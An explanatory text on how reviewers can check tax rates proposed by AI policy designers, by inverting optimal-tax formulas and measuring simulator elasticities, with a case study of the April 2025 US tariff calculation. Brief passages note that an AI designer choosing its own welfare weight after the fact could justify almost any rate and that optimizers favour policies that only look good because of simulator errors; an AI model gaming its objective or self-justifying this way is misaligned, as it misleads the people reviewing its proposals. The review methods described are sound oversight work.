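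Tax avoidance causes an error in the other direction, because the simple formula leaves out the tax that the government still collects on income people move into other forms. Piketty and colleagues extend the formula to include it. If the total elasticity is 0.5, half of the response is avoidance, and the government taxes the sheltered income at 20 percent, the best top rate is 61 percent instead of 57. Inverting the simple formula at 61 percent then gives an elasticity of 0.42 instead of 0.5.

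If the government instead taxes both kinds of income at the same rate, only the real response of 0.25 remains, and the best rate is 73 percent. The inversion correctly gives 0.25, although studies of the old tax system would have found 0.5.

Other policies need different formulas. The formula for a tariff depends on how much importers and foreign sellers adjust, and it doesn't use the Pareto parameter. For the income tax, the formula with a single a and g applies only to the top bracket. For the rate at a lower income level, g is the average weight on everyone with an income above that level, and a depends on how many people have incomes close to it compared with how many have incomes above it.

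### Why the check faults high rates but not low ones

Because g is a value judgment, the people who instruct the designer may reasonably choose a different one from the reviewer. The inversion formula shows how much this matters. For a given rate, the implied elasticity is (1 − g) multiplied by (1 − t)/(a t). If g cannot be negative, the first factor is at most one, and the implied elasticity is at most

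(1 − t)/(a t)

which is the figure in the table. Raising g from zero to one moves the implied elasticity from that cap down to zero.

A proposed rate of 80 percent has an elasticity cap of 0.17. A reviewer who believes that the elasticity is at least 0.2 can reject the rate without knowing the designer's values, because any concern for top earners would only have lowered the rate. In general, if L is the bottom of the published range, the highest rate that passes is 1/(1 + aL). The two narrower published ranges both start at 0.2, so any rate above 77 percent fails. With the range that starts at 0.07, rates above about 90 percent fail.

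A proposed rate of 40 percent implies an elasticity of 1.0 at g = 0, which is above most published estimates, so the rate looks too low. But at g = 0.6 it implies 0.4, which is an ordinary figure. Someone who thinks the elasticity is 0.2 can defend the same rate with g = 0.8. For every elasticity below the cap, some welfare weight between zero and one makes the rate optimal, so a low rate alone does not show that the simulator made an error.

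This changes if the reviewer knows g independently. For example, a finance ministry may have instructed the designer to maximize revenue from the top bracket, which sets g to zero. A 30 percent rate then implies an elasticity of 1.56, and the reviewer can flag the rate as too low, just as they could flag 93 percent as too high. The designer's instructions therefore help the reviewer, especially if someone fixed them before the optimization started, because a designer that picks its own g afterwards could use it to justify almost any low rate.

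If g is left open, the check cannot catch the 44 percent rate that came from overstating the elasticity, because a g of 0.47 would justify that rate at the true elasticity of 0.45. It can still catch the 93 percent rate, which implies an elasticity of at most 0.05 whatever the value of g. The check therefore misses some rates that are too low, but these lose much less revenue than rates that are too high.

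The rule that g cannot be negative is itself a value judgment, though a widely shared one. A negative weight means that society is better off when a top earner loses a dollar, even if nobody else receives it. Some people hold a view like this, for example because they think great fortunes corrupt politics. At an elasticity of 0.45, a 70 percent rate requires a weight of about −0.6, and a 93 percent rate requires about −8. A weight of −8 means that destroying a top earner's dollar is worth as much as giving eight dollars to average people, which hardly anyone who wants a high top rate would accept.

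### When part of the response is bargaining over pay

The cap has an exception. Piketty and colleagues divide the elasticity into three parts: e₁ for changes in real economic activity, e₂ for tax avoidance, and e₃ for bargaining over pay. The bargaining part can make a very high rate optimal even when reported incomes respond strongly and g is zero.

An executive can earn more by producing more, or by persuading the board to hand over a larger share of what the company already makes. Piketty and colleagues give the example of an economist who seeks a job offer from another university just to get a raise from their current one. If the raise does not make the economist more productive, the money comes from somebody else.

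In their model, top earners' bargaining gains reduce everyone's income equally, as would happen if all citizens owned equal shares in the companies. When a higher tax rate discourages bargaining, reported top incomes fall, but other people's incomes rise by the same total. The government can collect that gain through an equal charge on everyone, which does not affect anyone's incentives. So for each dollar of bargained pay that top earners give up, the government can collect a full dollar through this charge, but it loses the tax on the original dollar.

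In the earlier example, the threshold is $400,000 and the average income is $1.2 million. Suppose the total elasticity is 0.5, with 0.2 from real activity and 0.3 from bargaining. Raising the rate from 60 to 61 percent brings in $8,000 per top earner before anyone responds. Reported income then falls by $15,000, which costs the government $9,000 in tax. Under the simple formula, the increase is a mistake because it loses $1,000 per top earner. But three fifths of the $15,000 was bargained pay that now goes to other people, and their $9,000 gain makes the increase worthwhile.

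The gains run out at about 83 percent. There, one more percentage point cuts reported income by about $35,000 and costs $29,000 in tax. The mechanical gain is still $8,000, and other people receive $21,000, so the total is zero. If there is no avoidance and top earners' pay starts out equal to what they produce, the general formula is

t = (1 + a e₃)/(1 + a e)

where e is the total elasticity. With a = 1.5 this gives 1.45/1.75, or 83 percent.

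In this model, the 83 percent rate is correct and the true elasticity is 0.5. But a reviewer who solves the simple formula for the elasticity at that rate gets 0.14. This is below two of the three recorded starting points for the published range, so most reviewers would flag the rate.

If bargaining makes up a share k of the total response, the correct inversion at g = 0 is

e = (1 − t)/(a(t − k))

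For an 83 percent rate, this gives an implied elasticity of 0.14 when k is zero, 0.26 when k is 0.4 and 0.49 when k is 0.6. As k approaches 0.83, the implied elasticity grows without limit. The cap on the elasticity, which made the check independent of the designer's values, therefore depends on assuming that bargaining is unimportant.

The weight a reviewer gives this should depend on the evidence for a large e₃, which is suggestive at best. Piketty and colleagues compared 18 rich countries from 1975 onwards. The top 1 percent's share of income rose more in countries that cut their top tax rates more, with an overall elasticity of about 0.5. The elasticity was about 1 in the United States and only about 0.2 in Japan, Sweden and Italy. If lower taxes had made top earners more productive, the countries with the largest cuts should also have grown faster, but they did not. Piketty and colleagues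 infer from this that e₁ is at most 0.2.

They put e₂, the tax avoidance elasticity, close to zero because the top 1 percent's income share in the United States rose about as much with capital gains, a common form of sheltered income, as without them. That leaves an elasticity of at least 0.3 for bargaining.

The weak step is inferring e₁ from economic growth. Growth depends on much besides the top tax rate, and governments may have cut taxes because they expected their economies to slow down, which would hide a real benefit of the cuts. Piketty and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their cross-country comparison as a first step, not a proof. They also cite studies of individual companies that fit the bargaining explanation better than a competitive market for talent. For instance, companies often reward chief executives for good luck, such as a booming economy, without penalizing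 them equally for bad luck. Such studies show that bargaining happens, but not that it accounts for three fifths of the response to taxes.

Bargaining can also make a low rate optimal. Piketty and colleagues consider a country like Japan, with a = 2 and an elasticity of 0.25, where top earners might receive only half of what they produce. The rest of society then benefits when top earners work more, so the optimal top rate falls from 67 to 33 percent. Applying the simple inversion to 33 percent gives an elasticity of 1.0, four times the true value.

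A reviewer with access to the designer's simulator can test whether it contains bargaining. If bargaining explains a high proposed rate, other people's pretax incomes should rise in the simulator when the top rate goes up. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, the poorest taxpayers' incomes fell. In the running example, the 93 percent rate came from taxpayers who barely respond to anything, so bargaining would not justify it.

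### Solving the same equation for welfare weights

Economists were running optimal-tax formulas backwards long before anyone worried about AI designers, but usually to learn about governments' values. They assume an elasticity, take the tax rates that a country actually has, and solve for the welfare weights that would make those rates optimal. For the top bracket, this means rearranging the same condition once more:

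g = 1 − a e t/(1 − t)

The table shows the result for a = 1.5.

| Top rate | g if e = 0.05 | g if e = 0.25 | g if e = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.89 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 0.70 | −0.50 | −1.70 |
| 93% | 0.00 | −3.98 | −7.97 |

Bourguignon and Spadaro did this for the whole French income distribution, using a 1995 household survey and a computer model of the tax and benefit rules. They began with single people who lived almost entirely on their earnings. Income taxes and benefits alone gave these people marginal rates that rose from about 18 percent at the bottom to 36 percent at the top. Contributions to public health insurance added roughly 15 percentage points.

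Because French estimates of how much people change their work in response to taxes varied widely, Bourguignon and Spadaro tried a low elasticity of 0.1 and a high one of 0.5. When they left out the health contributions, both elasticities gave sensible weights, positive for everyone and smaller for people with higher wages. When they included the contributions, the low elasticity still gave sensible weights, but the high one gave negative weights for the top 5 percent. Bourguignon and Spadaro concluded that either the French authorities believed that people respond little to taxes, or they were willing to make the rich worse off for its own sake.

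They then found that the weights first turn negative at an elasticity of about 0.35 with the health contributions and 0.75 without them. Like the cap in the range check, each threshold is the highest elasticity at which the taxes can be optimal without a negative weight on anyone. The thresholds are not directly comparable with the figures for a = 1.5, because Bourguignon and Spadaro use the distribution of people's earning ability and the elasticity of work, not of taxable income. The French estimates they cite for men, 0.1 to 0.2, are below both thresholds, while the average for married women, about 0.5, is between them. So a reviewer's verdict on the French system could depend on whose elasticity they used and whether they counted health contributions as a tax.

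Bourguignon and Spadaro also prove that, under mild conditions, any tax system is optimal for some set of nonnegative weights if the assumed elasticity is low enough. In the first column of the table, for example, even a rate of 93 percent needs no negative weight. A government can therefore defend very high taxes by claiming that nobody responds to them. The range check tests that claim against the published estimates.

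The distribution of abilities can also be solved for, instead of e or g. Bourguignon and Spadaro describe work by Choné and Laroque that does this, assuming that the government cares only about the worst-off. Choné and Laroque showed that some distribution always makes the existing tax schedule optimal. Since any of these quantities can be adjusted to fit the schedule, a successful fit is little evidence that the assumptions behind it are true.

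An odd result is more informative, although the equation alone cannot identify its cause. Bourguignon and Spadaro note that strange welfare weights may mean that the assumptions about work or ability are wrong, which would be equally useful to know. Lockwood and Weinzierl faced the same ambiguity in *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy*, where they inferred weights from American tax policy between 1979 and 2010. They argue that either weights inferred in this way are a poor guide to what society should value, or some of the assumptions that economists routinely make when they evaluate welfare are wrong.

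The solution is to get the other unknowns from another source. *Tax-Benefit Revealed Social Preferences in Europe and the US* (2014) infers welfare weights for 17 European Union countries and the United States after estimating each elasticity from the same data that supply the incomes. A reviewer of an AI designer's proposal also needs more information than the rate provides. The proposed rate supplies one equation and tax records supply a, but the elasticity, the welfare weight g and the bargaining share remain unknown. The designer's instructions may specify g, and the simulator's rules for setting pay may determine the bargaining share. Without that information, the reviewer can still report which combinations would justify the rate. A rate of 80 percent requires an elasticity of at most 0.17 if there is no bargaining, or 0.33 if bargaining makes up 40 percent of the response. Both limits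 are lower if top earners' welfare is given any weight.

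## Comparing the published, implied and simulated elasticities

A rate can pass the range check even when the simulator behind it is badly wrong. Suppose a government values a dollar for top earners almost as highly as a dollar for anyone else (g = 0.89), and its designer proposes a top rate of 60 percent using the simulator whose taxpayers have an elasticity of only 0.05. A reviewer who does not know g and sets it to zero gets an implied elasticity of 0.44, which looks ordinary. But if the true elasticity is 0.45, the best rate given this government's values is about 14 percent.

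The reviewer could have caught this by varying taxes inside the simulator and measuring the simulated taxpayers' elasticity, called the *simulator elasticity*. Here it is 0.05, which is too low whatever the value of g. However, this check requires access to the simulator.

### Measuring the simulator elasticity

The reviewer picks a group of simulated top earners, runs the simulator at several top tax rates, and records the group's total reported income each time. Suppose the group reports $100 million at a rate of 50 percent and $98.9 million at 60 percent. The amount they keep from an extra dollar falls from 50 cents to 40 cents, or by a fifth, so the elasticity is ln(0.989)/ln(0.8), or 0.05. With more than two rates, the reviewer plots the logarithm of income against the logarithm of the share kept and fits a line, whose slope is the elasticity.

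The group must contain the same people at every rate. If the reviewer adds up only the incomes above the threshold, people who drop below it are left out of the total and the response looks too large. With a Pareto parameter of 1.5, this mistake would inflate the elasticity by 50%.

Some of the tested rates should be close to the proposed one, because the optimal-rate formula uses the elasticity at that rate. In a simulator fitted to a country with a 50 percent top rate, taxpayers may respond realistically between 45 and 55 percent but not above 80. The simulated taxpayers also need time to adjust after each rate change. If they are neural networks, they may need retraining.

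### Reading the three numbers together

The table shows four cases, all with a = 1.5 and a published range of 0.2 to 1.

| Proposed top rate | Implied elasticity (g = 0) | Simulator elasticity | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.05 | 0.05 | The rate rests on taxpayers who respond too little |
| 60% | 0.44 | 0.05 | Taxpayers respond too little, but something else holds the rate down |
| 83% | 0.14 | 0.50 | Taxpayers look realistic, but something else pushes the rate up |
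| 60% | 0.44 | 0.45 | No error found |

At a proposed rate of 93 percent, the implied and simulated elasticities agree but lie outside the published range, which is the clearest sign of a behavioral error. The simulated taxpayers barely respond to the tax, and 93 percent is the rate the formula gives for taxpayers who respond that little. The designer can then defend the rate only by arguing that the published range does not apply, for example because the proposal also abolishes most deductions.

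If the implied and simulator elasticities disagree, something other than the response of top earners is affecting the rate. In the second row, it is the welfare weight. The third row is the case in which top earners bargain for a larger share of their companies' income, and there the range check alone would have flagged a sound policy. Other possible causes are a legal maximum, effects on other people's incomes, and a search that stopped too early. The reviewer can check for these by reading the designer's instructions, seeing whether other people's incomes change with the top rate, and testing whether nearby rates score better.

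The last of these tests is worth running every time. Rawat (2026) notes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that trial-and-error methods, which the AI Economist also uses, can settle on an inferior policy without any sign that something went wrong.

A policy may be unsound even when all three elasticities agree. The simulated top earners might respond by working less, while real ones move their income into companies. The elasticity could be 0.45 in both cases, but the government would lose less revenue if the income moved into companies. A simulator could also exaggerate the benefits of spending the revenue. This would inflate the policy's predicted benefit without changing the rate that raises the most money, so the reviewer could not detect the error by comparing the elasticities.

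The implied and simulator elasticities need not match exactly, because the designer's search may stop slightly short of the best rate.

### The AI Economist

Zheng and colleagues released the first version of the AI Economist in 2020 and published the full study in *Science Advances* in 2022. They measured enough to attempt most of the comparison, although they did not set out to test a range check.

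In their simplest economy, 100 simulated workers each choose how many hours to work. A worker with an hourly wage w who works h hours at a tax rate t ends up with

(1 − t)wh − c h^3.5

plus an equal share of the tax revenue, which hardly depends on any one person's hours. The last term is the cost of effort. One more hour brings in (1 − t)w and costs 3.5c h^2.5. The worker stops where the two are equal, so hours are proportional to (1 − t)w raised to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4. A 1 percent increase in the share that workers keep therefore raises their income by 0.4 percent, and the simulator elasticity is 0.4. With the values of c and w that Zheng and colleagues used, the most skilled worker works 96 hours without a tax and 73 hours under a flat tax of 50 percent.

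Zheng and colleagues list the exponent of 3.5 among their settings, but the elasticity of 0.4 is derived here, using the formula 1/(exponent − 1). An exponent of 21 would give the elasticity of 0.05 in the running example, and a reviewer who saw that exponent in the code might not notice anything wrong.

The planner in this economy learned nearly the same tax schedule as the Saez formula prescribes, and the two did not differ significantly in welfare. This is expected if the implied and simulator elasticities agree, but it does not quite show that they do. Zheng and colleagues tried many elasticities in the formula and kept the one that led to the highest welfare, rather than using 0.4. The match shows that the planner found about the best schedule the formula can produce. To complete the comparison, someone would have to invert the planner's own rates and check whether the resulting elasticity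 is close to 0.4.

### Why the trading economy gave 0.87 and 3

The larger trading economy has no exponent from which to calculate the elasticity. Zheng and colleagues adjusted the cost of labor and other settings so that the income distribution would roughly resemble that of the United States in 2018. They did not adjust these settings to match a published elasticity, so the simulated taxpayers could be much more or less responsive than real ones.

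A regression on incomes under flat taxes gave an estimated simulator elasticity of about 0.87, which is within the range of 0.2 to 1. However, the Saez formula worked best with an elasticity of about 3.

The formula performed best with an elasticity of 3, but that does not make 3 the elasticity implied by the AI's tax policy. The AI planner's schedule had a different shape and scored 8 percent higher than the formula did with that input. The gap between 0.87 and 3 therefore shows that the formula fits this economy poorly.

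Inverting the planner's top rate would not have helped much either. The top bracket started at 510 coins, and under the planner's schedule at least 92 percent fewer incomes fell into it than under the other tax systems. When a bracket is almost empty, its rate hardly affects the score, so optimizing the score does little to determine that rate. A reviewer should check how many people pay a rate before inferring anything from it.

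The formula leaves out interactions between taxpayers, which Zheng and colleagues call a key factor in the gap. A reviewer who compared 0.87 with 3 would have concluded that something besides the taxpayers' own responsiveness mattered, as the further experiments showed.

The method used to measure the elasticity may also have contributed. High earners in the simulation learned to alternate between years of high and low income, which moved more of their income into low-rate brackets. A flat tax has no such brackets, so alternating saves no tax and the regression could not detect it. The regression also combined everyone's income, because estimates for separate income levels were too noisy to use. To check a top tax rate, the reviewer needs to know how top earners respond when only that rate changes and the rest of the proposed schedule stays in place.

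The same research group later tried another way to guard against simulator errors. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) applied the AI Economist to pandemic policy, using a simulator fitted to American data. They warn that learned policies may not transfer well to the real world if the simulation is wrong, so they tested theirs with infection rates that were too high or too low. The policies still performed well.

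A tax reviewer could test the prediction by raising the elasticity in the simulation. In the simplest economy of Zheng and colleagues, changing the exponent from 21 to 3.2 would increase the elasticity from 0.05 to 0.45. In the running example, the 93 percent rate would then raise about half as much revenue as the current rate of 50 percent. This test directly shows how much of the predicted benefit depends on the taxpayers' behavior, but the reviewer can run it only if they can make the simulated taxpayers more responsive.

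### The LLM Economist

Newer systems use large language models as both the planner and the taxpayers. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 workers with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Each worker has a written biography and a skill level drawn from American census data. One biography describes a 32-year-old entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers choose their weekly hours, and a planner based on the same model adjusts each bracket's tax rate by up to 20 percentage points at a time.

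With the seven American tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 percent compared with actual US rates, and an improved schedule raised it by 114 percent. Karten and colleagues call the improved schedule a Saez solution, but they found it by trying many rates near the planner's and keeping the best, not by calculating it from a single elasticity. The result shows that the planner had not found the best schedule, but it is not an independent check on the simulated workers, because their behavior determined both scores.

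A second experiment, with three brackets, is closer to the comparison a reviewer needs. Karten and colleagues changed the rates slightly around the planner's solution, estimated the workers' elasticity in each bracket and put the results into the formula. They do not report the elasticities, but the formula's rates were higher than the planner's in every bracket and led to higher welfare. Since a lower rate implies a higher elasticity, the planner's rates must imply higher elasticities than the simulated workers had, at least if the reviewer uses the same welfare weights and income distribution. The gap probably arose because the planner had not finished optimizing.

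The implied elasticity can be almost useless if the optimization stops short of the maximum. In a separate comparison of language models, the Llama planner reached 90 percent of the maximum welfare. Suppose the simulator in the running example has a correct elasticity of 0.45, and a designer reaches 90 percent of the maximum revenue. It could propose any top rate from 42 to 76 percent, and the implied elasticity could be anywhere from 0.92 to 0.21, which is nearly the whole published range. With GPT-4o, a stronger model, the planner reached 98.2 percent. The same calculation gives rates from about 52 to 67 percent and implied elasticities from 0.60 to 0.33.

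The experiments also found that simulated workers needed about 120 steps after a tax change to settle into new working hours. When the planner changed taxes every 8 or 16 steps, it reached less than 65 percent of the maximum welfare, compared with 90 percent when it waited 128 steps. A reviewer who changed a tax rate and measured incomes ten steps later would probably get the wrong elasticity.

In one version of the simulator, workers also lose utility when they are dissatisfied with their taxes. Karten and colleagues quote an entrepreneur who is satisfied as long as he keeps at least 65 percent of the next dollar and pays less than 25 percent of his income overall. With such thresholds, raising his marginal rate from 30 to 34 percent might change his behavior little, while raising it from 34 to 36 percent might change it a lot. A designer could then choose a rate just below the threshold,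 where the simulator elasticity is low on one side and high on the other. The formula assumes a smooth response and would not describe this choice well.

### TaxAgent

*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an economy of 50 households over 120 months, with wages, prices, savings and unemployment. Language models set each household's willingness to work and its spending each month. Another language model set the tax rates. The paper compared the results with those of US federal rates, a Saez formula and no taxes, and scored each system by multiplying equality by average wealth. The AI planner did about as well as the federal rates and the Saez formula for the first 40 months and best in the long run.

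Wang and colleagues print one of the planner's prompts in full, and it contains enough data for a rough estimate of the implied elasticity. The planner has just raised the top rate to 45 percent. The top bracket starts at $42,525 a month, and the four households above that line earn about $59,200 on average, so a is about 3.5. With g at zero, the implied elasticity is 0.34, which is well within the published range. Without the richest household it would be 0.23, so the estimate is very imprecise.

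Even a precise figure would be hard to interpret. The prompt includes past equality and productivity, but the planner's task is to build the society it considers best, using any rates it chooses. This does not define a quantity to maximize, so there is no particular g to put into the formula. The planner's new schedule of 10, 15, 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45 percent also looks more like a conventional progressive income tax than the result of a search. A language model could have produced it without learning anything about these households.

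Wang and colleagues do not report an elasticity for the households, but their results, taken at face value, suggest an unusual, negative one. Long-run unemployment was above 10 percent without taxes and between 2 and 5 percent under each of the three tax systems, so people seem to have worked less when they kept all of their income. In the AI Economist, by contrast, production was highest without taxes.

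The households might not actually prefer to work when taxes are high. Each tax system in the simulator shares its revenue equally, which may increase spending and therefore wages. To isolate the households' response to the tax rate, a reviewer would have to change the rate while holding wages and transfers fixed. A 45 percent top rate passes the range check even though nobody has established that the simulated households respond to taxes realistically.

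The comparison with the Saez formula is also doubtful. If nobody responds to taxes, the standard formula gives a rate of 100 percent whenever g is below one. Wang and colleagues' printed version gives the share of people with higher incomes, which is 50 percent at the median. At very high elasticities, it approaches the person's income in dollars, which cannot be a tax rate. This may be a misprint, but if their code uses the same formula, the system that the AI planner outperformed was not the Saez system.

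### Whether language models respond to taxes like people

A natural way to test whether language models can stand in for taxpayers is to check whether they reproduce the elasticities economists have measured. *What can LLMs tell us about the ETI?* (DeBacker and Ghenis, draft, February 2026) reports two such tests.

DeBacker and Ghenis first gave language models a laboratory experiment that other researchers had run with people. Participants choose how many hours to work at $20 an hour. Under one tax system, they pay 25 percent if they work up to 20 hours, and 50 percent of their whole income if they work more. Someone who works 20 hours takes home $300. Working longer reduces take-home pay until 30 hours, the maximum, when it is $300 again. Between 89 and 97 percent of the models' choices were below the 20-hour limit, compared with 78 to 88 percent of people's. From this, they calculate an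 elasticity of at least 0.53.

This apparently close match could come partly from arithmetic. Nobody can gain by working more than 20 hours, so a model can find the right answer without any realistic preference for free time. Under flat taxes of 25 and 50 percent, the models worked nearly all the hours available, which suggests an elasticity close to zero. People also worked about the same amount under both flat taxes, although they left more hours unused than the models did. A reviewer can therefore get very different elasticities from the same simulated workers, depending on the kind of tax used.

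In their second test, DeBacker and Ghenis described a taxpayer and a tax change to the models and asked how the person's taxable income would change. In one example, a software engineer earns $95,000 and her tax rate rises from 22 to 27 percent. The models chose among five answers, from a fall of at least 10 percent to a rise of at least 10 percent. GPT-4o's answers gave an average elasticity of 0.364, close to the 0.4 that Gruber and Saez found for the United States. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, gave 1.28.

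A designer's choice between these two models would greatly affect the top rate. With a = 1.5 and g = 0, an elasticity of 0.364 gives a top rate of 65 percent, while an elasticity of 1.28 gives 34 percent. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may give different results.

GPT-4o answered that income would stay about the same in 80.5 percent of cases, so given its overall average, the elasticity in the remaining cases must average about 1.9. This is partly due to the answer categories. For the software engineer, DeBacker and Ghenis count "somewhat lower" as a 6 percent fall in income, an elasticity of 0.94, and "much lower" as a 15 percent fall, an elasticity of 2.3. No single answer can express an elasticity of 0.4, so the average depends on how often the model chooses each category and on the number they assign to it.

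DeBacker and Ghenis write that higher earners respond more in the simulation, as they do in most studies of real taxpayers, but their regression for GPT-4o mostly shows the opposite. In two of its three versions that include income, elasticity is slightly lower at higher incomes. In the third, the effect of income depends on the size of the tax change and is negative for changes above about two percentage points. These estimates are imprecise, but they don't support using the model for top earners in particular.

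The elasticity also rises with the size of the tax change, by about 0.25 for every 10 percentage points. A simulator that uses this model could therefore match the published estimates for a small reform but overstate the response to a large one.

### Why a match with the literature can be circular

DeBacker and Ghenis suggest that GPT-4o learned sensible tax responses from its training data. That data probably included many of the studies a reviewer would use to build the published range. If so, a simulator elasticity of 0.364 is not independent evidence that the simulated taxpayers behave like real ones, because the model may be reproducing published findings on a familiar question. DeBacker and Ghenis also caution that their survey does not measure how people actually behave.

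The problem is worse for a designer than for a forecaster. A small change to an American tax bracket resembles many cases economists have written about. But an optimizer can also try a 93 percent rate, an unfamiliar set of deductions or a tax no country has used. The model then has few examples to repeat, and its answers could be wrong in either direction. As with other simulator errors, the optimizer will tend to choose policies that look good because of the mistakes.

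The language model that sets the rates may have been trained on the studies behind the published elasticities. In both the LLM Economist and the main TaxAgent experiments, the planner and the taxpayers are based on the same model. If the planner proposes a conventional top rate because such rates are common in its training data, the implied elasticity will probably fall within the published range. If the simulated taxpayers reproduce published estimates, the simulated elasticity probably will too. All three numbers could then agree because they come from the same literature, even if the simulator is wrong about the policy in question.

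A reviewer can reduce this problem by measuring the simulator elasticity at the proposed rate as well as for small changes to existing taxes. The reviewer can also reword the question so that it doesn't closely resemble the model's training data, for example by using an invented country and currency. If the elasticity changes a lot, the original result probably depended on familiar wording. A better test would use a real reform that economists evaluated only after the model's training ended. That would show whether the simulation can predict a response that wasn't in the training data, although it would provide little evidence about a 93 percent rate unless the reform was similarly extreme.

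## A case in which reviewers found the wrong elasticity: the US tariffs of April 2025

In April 2025, two economists checked an elasticity behind new US tariffs against the study the government had cited for it, and found that it should have been almost four times as high. People announced these tariffs, so the case is evidence about the method of comparison and not about AI designers. The formula behind the tariffs also aimed to balance trade instead of finding the best rate. But the reviewers' task was much the same as in a range check.

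### How the trade office calculated the tariffs

A tariff is a tax that a company pays when it imports goods. On April 2, President Trump announced tariffs of 10 to 50 percent on nearly every country and described each one as half of the trade barriers that the country imposes on the United States. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative published the method in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*. It had calculated the tariff that would eliminate the US trade deficit with each country and used that figure as a measure of the country's barriers, instead of measuring the barriers individually.

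The calculation uses two elasticities. The first, φ, is the *pass-through*, the percentage by which import prices rise for each percentage point of tariff. The second, ε, is the percentage by which imports fall when import prices rise by one percent. (The office defines ε as negative but then sets it to 4, so this section omits the minus sign.) With φ at 0.25 and ε at 4, a 10 percent tariff raises import prices by 2.5 percent, and imports fall by four times that, or 10 percent.

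If m is the value of imports from a country and x the value of exports to it, the tariff that closes the deficit is

**tariff = (m − x) / (ε φ m)**

Since 4 times 0.25 is 1, the elasticities cancel out, and the tariff is the deficit divided by imports. The government then halved the result and set a minimum of 10 percent.

Vietnam received one of the highest rates. Cole reports in *Trump’s Reciprocal Tariff Calculations Are Nonsense, Will Punish Mutually Beneficial Trade* that the United States imported $136.6 billion of goods from Vietnam in 2024 and exported $13.1 billion. The deficit of $123.5 billion is 90.4 percent of imports, and half of that is 45.2 percent. The announced rate was 46 percent, apparently because the government rounded some rates up.

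### The wrong price

Two days after the announcement, Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, published *President Trump’s Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025). They rejected the whole approach but also checked whether the office had applied its own formula correctly. The office had justified the 0.25 by citing a study as evidence that tariffs on China had little effect on retail prices. Corinth and Veuger pointed out that the formula requires the effect on import prices, which the same study had found to be nearly four times the office's figure.

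Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store*, had measured both effects for the American tariffs of 2018 and 2019. For import prices, they used government data that follow individual products from month to month, and compared Chinese goods subject to the tariffs with goods that were not. A 20 percent tariff led Chinese exporters to lower their prices by only 1.1 percent, so American importers paid 18.9 percent more. Dividing 18.9 by 20 gives a pass-through of 0.945.

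To measure retail prices, they collected online prices for more than 90,000 products at two large American retailers. A 20 percent tariff raised the price of an affected product by only 0.7 percent compared with similar unaffected products. The retailers apparently accepted lower profit margins. They had also stocked up before the tariffs took effect and later bought more from other countries.

Suppose a store imports a lamp for $50 and sells it for $100. After a 20 percent tariff, the lamp costs the store $59.45, but the customer pays only $100.70. The store has a strong reason to buy its lamps elsewhere, even though the customer barely notices the tariff. The office's ε describes how imports respond to the change in the store's cost, so multiplying it by the change in the retail price makes imports look much less responsive than they are.

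With a pass-through of 0.945, a 10 percent tariff reduces imports by 37.8 percent rather than 10 percent. A tariff of 23.9 percent (90.4/3.78) would then close the deficit with Vietnam, and half of that is 12.0 percent. Corinth and Veuger get 12.2 percent because they start from the announced 46 percent and multiply it by 0.25/0.945. In their table, no country's corrected rate exceeds 14 percent, and only twelve countries and territories remain above the 10 percent minimum.

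### The White House's reply

An anonymous White House official responded on April 8, and *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (Corinth and Veuger, 2025) reproduced the statement the next day. The official called it absurd to use wholesale prices, because people choosing between a BMW and a Chevy look at the retail price. The official also said the office had been cautious in setting the other elasticity, ε, at 4, since 2 might be more reasonable and would have doubled the tariffs.

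Corinth and Veuger answered that the office's own document defines φ as the response of import prices. They also thought the office's approach had a very weak basis if it could just as easily have doubled the tariffs by changing another number.

The official's arithmetic about ε is correct. The office's document cites one study that puts the long-run elasticity near 2 and others that put it near 3 or 4, and a higher value leads to lower tariffs. But this does not justify the pass-through value. The table shows Vietnam's halved rate for each combination of the two values.

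| | Pass-through 0.25 | Pass-through 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 4 | 45% | 12% |
| ε = 2 | 90% | 24% |

Even a reviewer who accepts the official's point about ε gets about half the announced rate once the pass-through is corrected.

The argument about retail prices would make sense if ε also measured the response to retail prices. But ε would then have to be much larger, because imports fell a lot in 2018 and 2019 while retail prices hardly moved. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, measured the overall response directly, without choosing a price. Between December 2017 and December 2019, the value of imports fell by roughly 2.8 percent for each percentage point of tariff. The office's two numbers imply a fall of 1 percent. ε would have to be 80 to produce a 2.8 percent fall with a retail pass-through of 0.035.

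Their figure for the year to September 2025 is only about 1.1, close to the office's value. But most of the new tariffs had been in force for less than six months by then, and Gopinath and Neiman caution that their estimate may reflect only part of the response. When they give more weight to products with more trade, they get 2.4 for 2025 and 3.5 for the earlier period.

### Neiman's account

Brent Neiman, one of the four economists who wrote the 2021 study, confirmed the criticism in *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs*, a New York Times essay reprinted by the Salt Lake Tribune. He would have used a pass-through of about 95 percent. He noted that the office referred to a different result from the study, about two retailers, and wrote that he did not know where the 25 percent came from or whether it was related to his work. He wanted the government to abandon the policy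 or, failing that, to divide the tariffs by four.

His doubt about the source is justified. The office's explanation refers to retail prices, but its number does not match the study's main retail estimate of 0.035. In the parts of the data with the most reliable product classifications, the estimate is between 0.08 and 0.16. If the office had used 0.035, Vietnam's rate would have been 323 percent even after halving.

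Alberto Cavallo, another co-author of the study, also found it unclear how the office had used the results. Confino (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations*, quotes him as saying the right figure is closer to 1 and would make the tariffs about four times smaller.

### What the correction leaves out

With a better pass-through, the office's formula gives a rate of 12 percent for Vietnam, but that does not make 12 percent a good tariff. Neiman objects to the goal itself, since one country can have a trade deficit with another for reasons unrelated to trade barriers. Americans buy a lot of clothing from Sri Lanka, for example, and Sri Lankans buy fewer American medicines and turbines. He also points out that the formula ignores retaliation, changes in the value of the dollar, and the way a tariff on one country shifts demand to others.

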